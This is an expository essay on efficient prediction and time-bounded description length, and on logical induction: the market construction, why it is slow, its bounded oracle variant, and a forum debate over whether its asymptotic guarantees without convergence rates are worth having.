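With unlimited time, describing a pair (x, y) takes as many bits as describing y and then x given y, up to a logarithmic term. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) recounts Longpré and Mocas's 1993 result that this rule fails for time-bounded description length, K^t, if one-way functions exist. Suppose f is one-way and maps the k-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. The pair (x, f(x)) takes about k bits to describe, because x determines f(x). But f(x) alone takes about k bits for most x, so the rule would leave only O(log k) bits for x given f(x). There are only polynomially many programs that short, so trying them all would invert f in polynomial time.

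The rule matters for prediction because a forecaster's total log loss is the sum of the losses on successive observations. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) recovers a version of the rule from a stronger assumption than the absence of one-way functions. The assumption is that an efficient randomised algorithm, given any n-bit string x and any t, can find a number between the length of the shortest program for x and K^t(x) + O(log n). This is equivalent to having an efficient algorithm that computes K^t for most random strings and reports failure on the rest. The absence of one-way functions gives only an algorithm that may return wrong answers without warning. The stronger assumption holds if all of NP is easy on average.

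Under it, the learner no longer needs the source to be typical. One algorithm predicts every s-bit source that runs in time t, including deep ones, for which the 2023 method may be no faster than brute force. It runs in time polynomial in t and needs about s·n²/(ε^6·δ^5) observations of n bits each, up to logarithmic factors. A second algorithm needs only about s/(ε²δ) observations, but it must know the total number in advance. Its running time is t^(O(1/δ)). For a fixed δ, this number of observations is optimal up to a constant factor, even compared with learners that have unlimited time.

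### Prediction and compression without assumptions

Hirahara and Nanashima also prove a result without any unproven assumption. They split the data into short blocks and measure how many bits a polynomial-time decoder needs to reconstruct each block, given all the earlier ones. A source is compressible in this sense if the expected total number of bits exceeds the source's entropy by at most a small fraction of the data's length. They prove that an efficient algorithm can predict the next bit to within any constant accuracy, in all but a small constant fraction of positions, if and only if the source is compressible.

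The predictor runs random programs that can read the earlier blocks. When one prints the part of the current block seen so far, the predictor uses that program's next bit as its prediction. Matching 20 bits takes about 2^20 attempts, or a million, up to a constant factor. If the program had to reproduce the whole history, the number of attempts would be exponential in the length of the data.

This method gives a family of predictors, one for each accuracy and each exponent in the time limit. If any efficient algorithm can approximate the true conditional probabilities of a source, some member of the family can too, though the exponent it needs depends on the source. A single polynomial-time predictor couldn't do this for every such source, because it would fail on the adversarial sequence used against the speed priors.

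The generator with a 128-bit seed is not compressible in this sense, because its entropy is at most 128 bits but an efficient code needs about 10,000. No efficient algorithm closely approximates the true conditional probabilities, which are nearly all 0 or 1 after the first 128 bits. The theorem gives no guarantee about the quality of predictions in this case, but an optimal polynomial-time estimator must still do about as well as every other efficient algorithm.

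### Predicting labels for unpredictable data

A learner may need to predict only the labels of data points, not the points themselves. In *Learning with Simulators* (2026), Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues study a learner who sees a data point in each of T rounds, guesses its yes-or-no label, and is then told the correct label. The points may depend on one another in any way. The labels come from a function f in a known class, and f is fixed before the points are drawn. The complexity of the class is its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules "yes if x is above some cutoff" has d = 1.

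If an adversary chooses the points, even a cutoff can be impossible to learn, because the adversary can place each new point in the middle of the range where the cutoff might still be. Voitovych and colleagues assume instead that an unknown K-bit program generates the points, and that the learner knows a polynomial bound on the program's running time. They build a simulator that draws points from a mixture of all such programs. The simulator gives every sequence of points at least 1/R times its probability under the true process, where R is about K²·2^K.

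The learner draws T sample points from the simulator and lists every way in which functions in the class can label them. There are at most about T^d labelings. A standard learning algorithm turns each labeling into a candidate rule, and the learner then follows the candidates at random, with more weight on those that have made fewer mistakes. On sequences from the simulator, the best candidate makes about d mistakes on average. On sequences from the true process, it can make up to R times as many. With the cost of finding the best candidate, the regret is at most a constant times

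d·log T + d·K²·2^K.

The running time is polynomial in T^d and in the time bound for the source, so it is polynomial in T for any fixed d. This assumes a subroutine that takes any set of labels and finds a function in the class consistent with them, if one exists.

The same paper gives a much better regret bound, d·log T + d·K, for an algorithm whose running time is exponential in T. This bound is linear in the program's length, as Solomonoff's is. For d = 1 and K = 20, the second term is 20 for the slow algorithm and about 420 million for the fast one, before constant factors. For K = 128, it is 128 for the slow algorithm and about 6 × 10^42 for the fast one. An algorithm can't make more than T mistakes in T rounds, so the fast algorithm's bound is uninformative until T exceeds this term. The bound still shows that average regret tends to zero for every fixed source, but it is numerically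 useful only for short programs.

The result is compatible with the cryptographic obstacle. The points may come from a program that picks a random seed and runs a pseudorandom generator, in which case K includes the generator's code but not the seed. The learner can learn which points get the label "yes" even though it can't predict the next point.

Better efficiency requires a stronger simulator, which can continue a sequence from the points already seen. With such a simulator and a subroutine that finds the function with the fewest errors, Voitovych and colleagues get a regret of about √(dT(1 + D)) in time polynomial in T, where D is the simulator's excess log loss on the true process. The labels no longer have to come from a function in the class. For the mixture of all fast programs, however, continuing a sequence is universal extrapolation, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist.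 Continuation is feasible for narrower families, such as systems whose state changes by an unknown linear rule plus random noise, where the learner can efficiently sample continuations from a mixture over the possible rules.

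## What does logical induction guarantee, and why is it so slow?

Optimal estimators and sequence predictors each handle one stream of similar questions, but a mathematician has doubts about many unrelated statements at once, and those statements don't come from a known distribution. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), and revises those probabilities each day.

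### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents on day n means a probability of 75%. The market has to buy and sell any number of shares at the prices it posts.

The market gets its information from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set of sentences each day and never retracts one. In the standard example, on day n it outputs every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

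A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. The number of shares must depend continuously on the prices. A trader can gradually buy more as a price falls from 51 cents to 49, but it can't switch abruptly from selling to buying at 50.

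Most sentences stay unsettled for a long time, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares in every plausible world. A world is plausible on day n if it labels every sentence true or false, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything released so far true. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

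Suppose that the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and that the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By the end of day 9 it has paid $4.50, and in the worst plausible world its shares are worthless. From day 10 on, every plausible world values each share at $1, so the trader has made 50 cents on every share it has bought. Its profit grows without limit, and it never risked losing more than $4.50, so it exploits the market.

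A trader can also profit from sentences that deduction never settles. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once deduction proves "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The logical induction criterion adapts the Dutch book argument to limited reasoners in two ways. First, as in Hacking's version, a case counts as possible until someone has ruled it out. Second, the bookmaker has to work in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

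### What the criterion implies

The guarantees all have the same kind of proof, which describes a trader that would exploit the market if the guarantee failed.

The first is convergence: the price of each sentence tends to a limit. If some price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high. It would gain at least 20 cents per cycle and never own more than one share. It wouldn't have to foresee the swings, because it reads the price before it trades. (To respect continuity, the real trader phases its orders in gradually.)

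The limits obey the laws of probability exactly. The prices of theorems tend to 1 and those of refutable sentences to 0, and if A and B can't both be true, the limit for "A or B" is the sum of the limits for A and B. Garrabrant and colleagues call this limit coherence. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute gets a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If its price sank to zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but the value of its shares would grow without bound in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true. The continuum hypothesis therefore has a probability in this theory, but the criterion doesn't determine its value.

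The limiting prices can also predict data if the language has symbols for unknown bits that no axiom mentions. They give every finite bit string at least a fixed fraction C of its probability under the Solomonoff prior, so their total log loss exceeds that prior's by at most log2(1/C) bits. But like the Solomonoff prior, they are uncomputable.

A much simpler program could also get every theorem right in the limit, by searching for proofs and raising a theorem's price to $1 when it finds one. Provability induction is harder to achieve because it constrains the price of each sentence on a particular day. If a polynomial-time program writes down a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, the price of φ_n on day n tends to $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

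For example, take a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this in general. Let φ_n be the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2". Each φ_n is a theorem, because running the program on input n would prove it, and it can be written down quickly without running the program. If the price of φ_n on day n were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one such share, wait until the deductive process confirmed the sentence, make a profit of at least 10 cents, and repeat. The wait could be longer than the age of the universe, but the criterion includes no penalty for waiting.

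The prices also become consistent with logical relationships between sentences that are still unsettled. If φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n say that the program's output on input n is 0, 1 and 2, their prices on day n add up to nearly $1 for large n, even if nothing indicates which is true.

### A far digit of π

When a question is too hard to settle in time, the price should match how often similar sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the decimal digits of π at positions Ack(n,n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. In its usual version, Ack(3,3) is 61, and Ack(4,4) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Let φ_n be the sentence that the digit at position Ack(n,n) is a 7.

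The theorem requires these sentences to be pseudorandom, meaning that 10% of the sentences selected by any rule in a certain class are true in the long run. A rule gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, with an infinite total, so in the simplest case it picks out an infinite subset. It must run in polynomial time, but it may use the market's prices as long as the weights depend on them continuously. If the sentences meet this requirement, the price of φ_n on day n tends to 10 cents. Nobody has proved that the digits of π have this property, so the 10% is conditional, like the hidden bit's probability of 1/2. The price of each φ_n still moves to $0 or $1 eventually, once deduction settles φ_n.

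The positions have to be remote because the rules can take the market's prices as input. Computing those prices takes far longer than polynomial time, and if the market could compute the digit by day n, its prices might reveal it.

Calibration is more delicate for logical inductors than for optimal estimators. Let φ_n be a sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program writes down and that deduction eventually proves or disproves. Suppose the price of φ_n on day n lies between a and b for infinitely many n. (The exact statement softens the cutoffs at a and b.) Then the share of true sentences among these φ_n comes arbitrarily close to the range from a to b infinitely often, and if the share converges, its limit lies in that range.

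The weaker conclusion is sometimes the best possible. Suppose one distant digit of π decides a single sentence, a second digit decides the next 10, a third the next 100, and so on, with an even digit making every sentence in its group true. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents. But if the group of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the next 10,000 are false, at least 90% of the first 11,111 are false. A forecaster who always says 50% looks badly calibrated most of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the prices still tend to 50 cents here, provided the digits look random to rules that select sentences sparsely enough for earlier answers to arrive between selections.

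The last guarantee is self-trust. Let f(n) be a day later than n, and let I be 1 if the price of φ_n on day f(n) is clearly above p and 0 if it is below p, with a gradual transition in between. If E_n is the market's expectation on day n, then for large n

E_n[φ_n · I] ≥ p · E_n[I], up to an error that tends to zero.

When E_n[I] isn't too small, dividing by it shows that a sentence's probability today, conditional on its later price being above p, is at least about p. For example, suppose a claim about a digit is priced at 10 cents today. Conditional on its price being above 95 cents on day f(n), the claim's probability today is at least about 95%. A related theorem says that today's price is close to the market's current expected value of the later price, so the expected change is close to zero.

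These guarantees all concern large n. Someone could set every price on day 23 to zero and the market would still be a logical inductor. Similarly, an optimal estimator may give absurd answers on inputs up to any fixed size and still be optimal.

### Building the market

The algorithm has three parts. The easiest to understand is MarketMaker, which handles a single trader. Each day, it takes the trader's strategy as input and searches for prices at which the strategy gains almost nothing in any world.

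Suppose a rule raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader buys at the current prices, lowers it by the number the trader sells, and keeps the result between $0 and $1. Because the trader's strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it can't profit. If it buys 10 × (0.7 − p) shares at price p, the fixed point is $0.70, where it doesn't trade. If it buys one share at any price, the fixed point is $1.

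If trading strategies didn't have to be continuous in prices, a trader could profit at any price. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. It would then buy the sentence only when it is true and sell it only when it is false.

Fixed points may involve irrational prices, so MarketMaker instead uses rational prices that limit the trader's gain on day n to 2^(−n) dollars. These gains total less than $1 over all days.

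Budgeter limits a trader's losses to a budget of b dollars. If the trader could already have lost b dollars in some plausible world, Budgeter stops it from trading. Otherwise it scales the day's order down until no plausible world puts the trader over budget. Suppose a trader with a $3 budget has lost $2 in one plausible world, and its next order could lose another $4 there. Only $1 is left, so Budgeter cuts the order to a quarter of its size. If a trader would never exceed its budget, Budgeter leaves its orders unchanged.

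TradingFirm combines all polynomial-time traders into one. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the firm lists pairs of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and a program that hasn't finished by then makes no trade that day. On day n the firm includes the first n traders on the list, each with every possible budget, and gives trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). Budgets above a certain size make no difference, so a finite formula covers all of the infinitely many budgets.

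The complete algorithm runs MarketMaker against TradingFirm, and MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1. If a polynomial-time trader could exploit the resulting prices, its gains would be unlimited. The firm would make a fixed fraction of those gains, while its other traders could lose at most $2 in total. The firm's total gain would then exceed $1, so no such trader exists.

The protection against a particular trader can also be weak, because it depends on the trader's weight. Trader 10 with a $5 budget has a weight of 2^(−15), or 1/32,768, so the argument allows it to gain up to 3 × 32,768 dollars, or about $98,000. If it gains 10 cents from each theorem that the market underprices, the market can make nearly a million such mistakes before the trader reaches that limit. By comparison, a Bayesian mixture that gives a hypothesis the same weight loses at most 15 bits more than that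 hypothesis.

### Where the time goes

Just running the traders takes a lot of computation. Each trader has a polynomial time limit, but the list includes limits of every degree, so no single polynomial bounds them all.

Budgeter then has to check every plausible world. If the traders have traded in m sentences, there can be 2^m ways to label them true or false, and checking which of these are consistent with the released theorems is a satisfiability problem. Coherent probabilities, discussed at the start, are hard to compute for the same reason. The limit on a trader's orders is a minimum over all the plausible worlds, so the formula Budgeter outputs can also be exponentially long.

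MarketMaker finds prices by brute force, trying one list of rational prices after another. With 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are 101^20 lists, or about 10^40. The required precision also increases every day. A better search method might help, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds approximate Brouwer fixed points in general.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give an operation count. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. Jessica Taylor, a coauthor, later described it as super-exponential but still primitive recursive, provided that the deductive process is primitive recursive too. Roughly, this means the algorithm needs only loops whose number of rounds is known before they start. The Ackermann function eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function, so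 for large enough n, such a market doesn't have time to compute the digit of π at position Ack(n,n) by day n using any known method.

Better engineering could reduce the running time, but not to polynomial. Suppose some program computed a logical inductor's day-n prices in time polynomial in n, and take the sentence "my price on day n is below 50 cents", which Gödel's self-reference technique lets us write in arithmetic. A trader could run the program to learn the price, and so whether the sentence is true. It would buy if the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents once deduction settled the sentence. If it waited for each trade to settle before making the next, it would never have more than 50 cents at risk, so it would exploit the market. The trader orders a fixed number of shares, which satisfies the continuity rule.

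The argument resembles the one against polynomial-time speed priors. A real logical inductor avoids this problem because its prices take too long for traders to compute in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of this sentence tends to 50 cents, and that polynomial-time traders can't profit by guessing whether it will be above or below 50 cents. A logical inductor therefore needs more than polynomial time, but the argument doesn't show that its running time has to be super-exponential.

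The number of days a price takes to become accurate is a separate problem, because no computable function can give, for every theorem and tolerance, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that tolerance of $1. Such a function could be used to decide which sentences are theorems.

### Ahead in days, behind in steps

Logical inductors are slow, but Garrabrant and colleagues can say that they "outpace" deduction because the pace is measured in days, and a day has no fixed length. The nth theorem in a sequence may have a price close to $1 on day n, even though it doesn't appear until day f(n), long afterward. This comparison does not include the number of steps the market used on day n.

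Suppose, for illustration, that the market needs 2^(2^n) steps to set its prices on day n. On day 10 that is 2^1024, or about 10^308 steps. If a proof of the tenth theorem can be found in 2^10 = 1,024 steps, proving the theorem takes far fewer steps than pricing it. The market is ahead of the deductive process only because that process releases its results so slowly.

If finding the proof takes 2^(2^(2^n)) steps instead, the market needs less computation than the proof search. On day 3 it uses 256 steps to price a theorem whose proof takes 2^256, or about 10^77, steps to find. Provability induction puts no limit on the length of the proofs, and the market's running time doesn't depend on the sequence of theorems. So there are always sequences of theorems, easy to write down but extremely hard to prove, for which the market needs fewer steps as well as fewer days than direct computation.

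### Exponential-time traders on a sparser calendar

The distinction between polynomial-time and exponential-time traders matters less than it seems to, because the length of a day is arbitrary. Garrabrant proved that every logical inductor contains a stronger one. If you keep only the prices from days 2^(2^n) (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on) and renumber those days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, no exponential-time trader can exploit the resulting prices. The deductive process has to be sampled on the same days and renumbered the same way.

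To prove this, suppose an exponential-time trader exploited the sparse market. On day n of that market, it takes at most c·2^(n^c) steps for some constant c. That day is day N = 2^(2^n) of the original market, and since 2^n eventually outgrows n^c, the trader's running time is eventually less than N. With c = 2, for example, it takes at most about 67 million steps on day 5, which is day 4,294,967,296 of the original market. A polynomial-time trader could therefore copy it on days 4, 16, 256 and so on of the original market and do nothing in between. That trader would exploit the original market, which is impossible.

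The same argument works for other pairs of complexity classes. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit on traders, such as a constant multiple of n^2 steps, would give a "dumber" inductor that runs faster. The guarantees compare the market with traders of a chosen speed, but we can infer little from that speed about how much computation the market itself needs.

The converse of Garrabrant's theorem fails. Good prices on days 4, 16 and 256 don't restrict the prices on the days in between, so the full sequence may not even converge.

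### Moving the cost into an oracle

Appel, Kosoy's co-author on optimal estimators, proposed a variant with explicit resource limits, called bounded oracle induction. Traders run for at most f(t) steps on day t, where f is chosen in advance, and the market considers strings of l(t) bits, each describing a possible world.

The market can consult a bounded reflective oracle. Given a randomised program and a number p, the oracle reports whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The program may itself consult the oracle, within a time limit, so it could create a paradox, for example by querying the oracle about itself and doing the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids such paradoxes because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. This freedom plays the same role as continuity for ordinary traders. The proof that such oracles exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point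 theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's.

In this variant, a trader bets that the true world satisfies a logical constraint, which it may choose at random. The market defines its distribution over worlds partly in terms of that same distribution. To draw a world, it usually picks a trader and a budget at random, with smaller budgets more likely, and draws from its distribution conditioned on the trader's constraint. If the trader might be over budget, the market ignores the constraint. With a small probability, it draws a world uniformly instead. Backing a constraint is equivalent to buying shares in it. When the market gives a constraint a probability of 25%, a dollar bet on it pays $4 if the constraint holds.

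The oracle finds the fixed point and solves satisfiability problems, the two tasks that make the original algorithm so slow. If any of the 2^m assignments to m variables satisfies a formula, a random assignment does so with probability at least 2^(−m), so the market can test satisfiability by querying the oracle on whether this probability is above 2^(−m−1). Since the prices come from a single distribution over worlds, they are coherent on every day instead of only in the limit.

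Appel's bound concerns the programs that the oracle has to handle. Their running time is of the order of

l(t)^3 + t^3·l(t)^2 + l(t)·f(t) + f(t)·log f(t).

If traders get t^3 steps and the market considers t^2 bits, the largest term is t^7. This is a polynomial, so the construction takes fairly little computation apart from answering the oracle's queries. But that doesn't make the market efficient, because nobody knows how to answer those queries in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method would solve SAT and prove that P equals NP.

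No trader that runs in fewer than f(t) steps can exploit this market. Appel left open whether the market has all the other properties of a logical inductor. Its traders can lose at most $1 a day, and most of the traders in the original proofs can work within that limit. He identified two traders that would need changes, including the one used to prove the theorem about conditioning on new axioms.

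### A distribution or a stream of proofs

Optimal estimators and logical inductors must both withstand polynomial-time gamblers, but a logical inductor's gamblers, called traders, pick the sentences they bet on. With no distribution to average over, the logical induction criterion adds up each trader's gains over days, as the deductive process reveals what the shares are worth.

A logical inductor can therefore price "7614829 is prime" without information about the population 7614829 came from. But the price is guaranteed only to tend to zero, with no guarantee about its value on any particular day. A guarantee of something like the estimator's 24% holds only for whole sequences of sentences, and only when neither polynomial-time rules nor the inductor's own prices can separate the true sentences from the false ones.

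Logical induction relies on a deductive process that keeps supplying theorems, which is a substantial assumption. An estimator's definition refers to the true answers but doesn't require anyone to reveal them. A logical inductor's guarantees about frequencies and calibration cover only sentences that deduction eventually settles. The inductor can still assign probabilities to sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved, whereas an estimator's definition requires every question to have an answer.

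The two theories also differ in whether they guarantee existence. An optimal estimator may not exist, but if it does, it runs in polynomial time. Every deductive process has a logical inductor, but the self-referential sentence forces that inductor to be slower than all of its traders. Estimators avoid this kind of self-reference because the problem is fixed before anyone proposes an estimator, so its questions can't be about that estimator's answers.

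## Is a guarantee without a convergence rate worth having?

The theorems about logical inductors hold for large enough n, but none of them specifies how large n must be. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds", but they hope it will lead to useful methods, as Solomonoff's equally impractical theory did. A critic named Rob, who posted as IAFF User 240 on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, doubted that the theorems justify this hope. His essay started a long exchange with Vanessa Kosoy and others about the value of purely asymptotic guarantees.

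### One trader at a time

Rob's main objection is that the logical induction criterion deals with each trader separately. It rules out unlimited profits, but it doesn't limit how long the market takes to correct the prices a trader was exploiting.

Convergence can be pointwise or uniform. Suppose a learner has to learn infinitely many patterns, numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. Convergence is pointwise if, for each pattern, there is a day after which the learner's error on it stays below 1%. It is uniform if a single day works for all of them. A learner that needs until day 2^k to learn pattern k eventually learns every pattern, so it converges pointwise but not uniformly. On any day, it still has infinitely many patterns left to learn, and by day 1,000,000 it has learned only the first 19.

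Logical inductors have only a pointwise guarantee. The standard construction adds one trader a day, so the prices on day 100 depend on only the first 100 traders. We usually don't know when the trader that would enforce a particular pattern is added. Rob concluded that we can't infer from the logical induction criterion that the market has learned any particular pattern by a given day.

Rob compared this with two ways of finding a root of a function. Newton's method follows the slope of the function towards zero, while the other method lists the rational numbers in an arbitrary order and tries one per step. Both converge, because the best guess so far eventually gets as close to the root as we like. For the square root of 2, Newton's method starting from 1 gives 1.5, 1.41667, 1.4142157 and then a fraction that is correct to 11 decimal places. Listing the fractions between 1 and 2 in order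 of their denominators takes about 67 billion steps to reach one that good. A proof of convergence doesn't distinguish between the two methods, so in his view it is poor evidence that a method is good.

Kosoy argued that the comparison is unfair because it is obvious that some sequence of guesses converges to a root, but not that any market can withstand every polynomial-time trader. Proving that one can is therefore progress, even if the property is weak. She also found the listing of rationals contrived in a way that the market isn't, though she admitted this was subjective. Her first reason seems right to me as a defence of the theorem, but it doesn't answer Rob's point about what we can infer from it.

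Rob also gives a sharper example, in which the algorithm is changed to stop adding traders after a number far larger than any computer will ever reach. The theorems about all polynomial-time traders no longer apply, yet nobody would ever see a difference in the prices. Kosoy answered that the changed algorithm still withstands every trader it includes, and that a typical theorem needs only a few of them. Provability induction, for example, needs one trader for each sequence of theorems and each tolerance. This is true, but it supports Rob's view that any useful finite-time guarantee has to come from the list of traders and their weights, which the criterion doesn't specify.

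The freedom to choose the weights can matter even in the long run. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between outputting 5 and 10, where its utility is the number it outputs. With some logical inductors, the agent fails to learn to choose 10. The counterexample gives a single trader most of the wealth at the start.

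### Why uniform convergence is too much to ask

Kosoy replied that convergence can't be uniform, in logical induction or anywhere else. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for the first million days, no learner can tell them apart before then. Ordinary Bayesian learning has the same limitation, and how quickly it finds the right hypothesis depends on that hypothesis's prior weight. She also pointed to Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions, under which Bayesians who agree on what is possible eventually make nearly the same forecasts. Their paper has been influential even though it doesn't give convergence rates either.

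Another participant showed that a uniform limit on traders' profits is impossible too. The digits of π at three remote positions form one of 1,000 combinations. If nothing favours any combination, each should cost about a tenth of a cent. But some trader has the right combination written into its program and can multiply its money by about 1,000. However long the market runs, there are always harder facts built into some trader's program. The participant also noted that pointwise guarantees cover more than they seem to, because one trader can enforce a polynomially growing set of patterns.

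Kosoy's other comparison was with structural risk minimization, a method from statistical learning theory. The learner arranges its rules in nested classes, such as polynomials of degree at most 1, 2, 3 and so on, and chooses a class by weighing its fit to the data against its complexity. The error bound depends on which class contains the best rule. Rob objected that the order of the classes isn't arbitrary, because the VC dimension of each class appears in the bound. Kosoy answered that you can turn any list of rules into nested classes by taking the first rule, the first two, and so on, and the VC dimension never decreases from one class to the next.

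The order of the list is a choice, but structural risk minimization gives an explicit rate once someone has made it. For example, suppose a learner tests the first 1,000 yes-or-no rules on the list against 10,000 independent examples and picks the one with the fewest errors. By a standard bound, with 95% probability its error rate is within 4.6 percentage points of the best of those rules. For the first million rules, the figure is 5.9 points. The logical induction criterion gives no comparable bound, even for a trader whose position on the list is known.

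### No computable waiting time

A commenter named Alex made the stronger argument that no computable function computes how long a logical inductor must run before its price for a given sentence is within a given distance of the limit.

To see why, suppose there were such a function. For any sentence, we could calculate a day on which its price is within 25 cents of its limit, run the market until then, and put the sentence in a set S if its price is above 50 cents. The price of a theorem tends to $1, so it would be at least 75 cents on that day, and every theorem would be in S. The price of a refutable sentence tends to zero, so no refutable sentence would be in S. Undecidable sentences could be in S or outside it. S would therefore be a computable set that separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones.

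No such set S exists if the axioms are consistent and include basic arithmetic. Gödel's technique gives a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not in S". If the sentence is in S, the computation that shows this can be turned into a proof that it is in S, which refutes the sentence, but S contains no refutable sentences. If the sentence isn't in S, the computation that shows this can be turned into a proof of the sentence, but S contains every provable sentence.

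Garrabrant and colleagues prove their similar result, about bounds that cover only theorems, differently. Given such a bound, one can search at the same time for a proof of a given sentence and for a day on which its price is lower than the bound allows for a theorem. If the sentence isn't a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search eventually succeeds. One of the two searches therefore always finishes, which would give a method for deciding what is provable.

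Provability induction has the same problem, even though it concerns the price of the nth theorem on day n. Alex argued that it too guarantees only that the pattern will hold eventually, and a simple case confirms this. A sequence that repeats the same theorem every day is a legitimate sequence of theorems, so a computable waiting time for all sequences would include one for every individual theorem.

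However, the argument applies to any computable sequence of prices that tends to $1 for theorems and $0 for refutable sentences, not just to logical inductors. The simplest example is a program that prices every sentence at 50 cents until it finds a proof or a refutation. So the result is no reason to prefer another method with the same limits to a logical inductor. It also doesn't rule out computable waiting times for narrower classes of sentences, such as claims about computations with a known time limit. Kosoy and Appel designed optimal estimators for questions of this kind.

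Alex's conclusion was about what the theorems imply in practice. An asymptotic result is encouraging when similar problems also tend to have good finite bounds, but here the most natural finite bound is known to be impossible. That is a good reason not to treat the price of an arbitrary sentence as nearly final, even on a very late day. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the algorithm, because a different kind of finite bound is available.

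### Counting mistakes instead of days

During the exchange, Kosoy gave a bound of this kind. It uses the notation of Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, which adapts the market to forecasting a sequence of observations. Traders are called gamblers there, and the market is called a forecaster. Gambler k has weight ξ(k) and a budget of c has weight ζ(c), with each set of weights adding up to 1. Let Vmin and Vmax be the lowest and highest total payoffs that gambler k's bets so far could still have, given the observations to date. If Vmin has stayed above −b up to time m, then up to that time

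Vmax ≤ (Σ_c ζ(c)·c) / (ξ(k) · Σ_{c>b} ζ(c)).

The numerator is the average budget. The denominator is a share of the mixture that is certain to bet exactly as gambler k does, because budgets above b never restrict k's bets. The argument is then much the same as for the original market. The mixture as a whole never profits, so this share can gain no more than the rest can lose, which is at most the average budget.

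The bound holds at every finite time, not just asymptotically. It also partly answers the complaint that most traders are missing on any given day. Kosoy's published proof adds gambler k only at time k, but she noted that gamblers with bounded bets can all take part from the beginning. However, her paper sets aside how much computation the forecasts require, and a real algorithm could only approximate the infinite mixture.

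The bound depends heavily on the choice of weights. With weights of 2^(−k) and 2^(−c), as in the original logical inductor, the bound for gambler 100 with b = 5 is about $8 × 10^31. Kosoy's proof uses weights proportional to 1/(k + 1)^2 and 1/c^3, which reduce the bound to about $1.7 million.

This is also why Kosoy wanted to favour simple traders. She suggested giving each trader a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its program in bits, so a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. If traders are instead listed by length and trader k has a weight of 2^(−k), the same program comes after about a million shorter ones, and its weight is below 2^(−1,000,000). Rob agreed that results for a good ordering would be interesting, and thought they would be the real test of whether such methods could work in practice.

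A limit on profit becomes a limit on mistakes if the trader earns something from each mistake. The original algorithm limits trader 10, with a $5 budget, to about $98,000, which allows nearly a million mistakes at 10 cents each. Reinvesting gives a much tighter limit. Suppose the trader starts with $4, spends everything on a theorem priced below 90 cents, waits for deduction to confirm it, and repeats. Its money grows by at least a ninth each time and would pass $98,000 in fewer than 100 purchases, so the market can sell it underpriced theorems in this way fewer than 100 times. This is close to the Bayesian figure, since a mixture that gives the right deterministic hypothesis a weight of 2^(−15) can assign the true next bit a probability below 90% at most 98 times.

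The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. For example, the program that waits for a proof or refutation changes each sentence's price at most once, but no computable function gives, for each sentence, a day by which any change will have happened.

The mistake bound also doesn't count mistakes that occur while the trader's money is tied up in unsettled bets. If deduction confirms day n's theorem only on day 2^n, the reinvesting trader can buy on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and then cannot buy again until day 2^65,536. The market could underprice every theorem in between without exceeding the bound. Forecasting the next observation avoids this delay, because each bet is settled as soon as the observation arrives. The bound is therefore much more useful for the forecasting problems that interested Kosoy than for theorems with long proofs.

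### Three different kinds of slowness

Much of the disagreement becomes clearer once we separate the time needed to compute each day's prices, the number of days before the prices are accurate, and whether anyone can calculate that number in advance. A predictor can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Bayesian mixture over 128-bit seeds needs few observations, and we know how many in advance, but computing its predictions is infeasible. The program that prices sentences at 50 cents until it settles them can run with very little computation each day, but the number of days before its prices are accurate is not computable.

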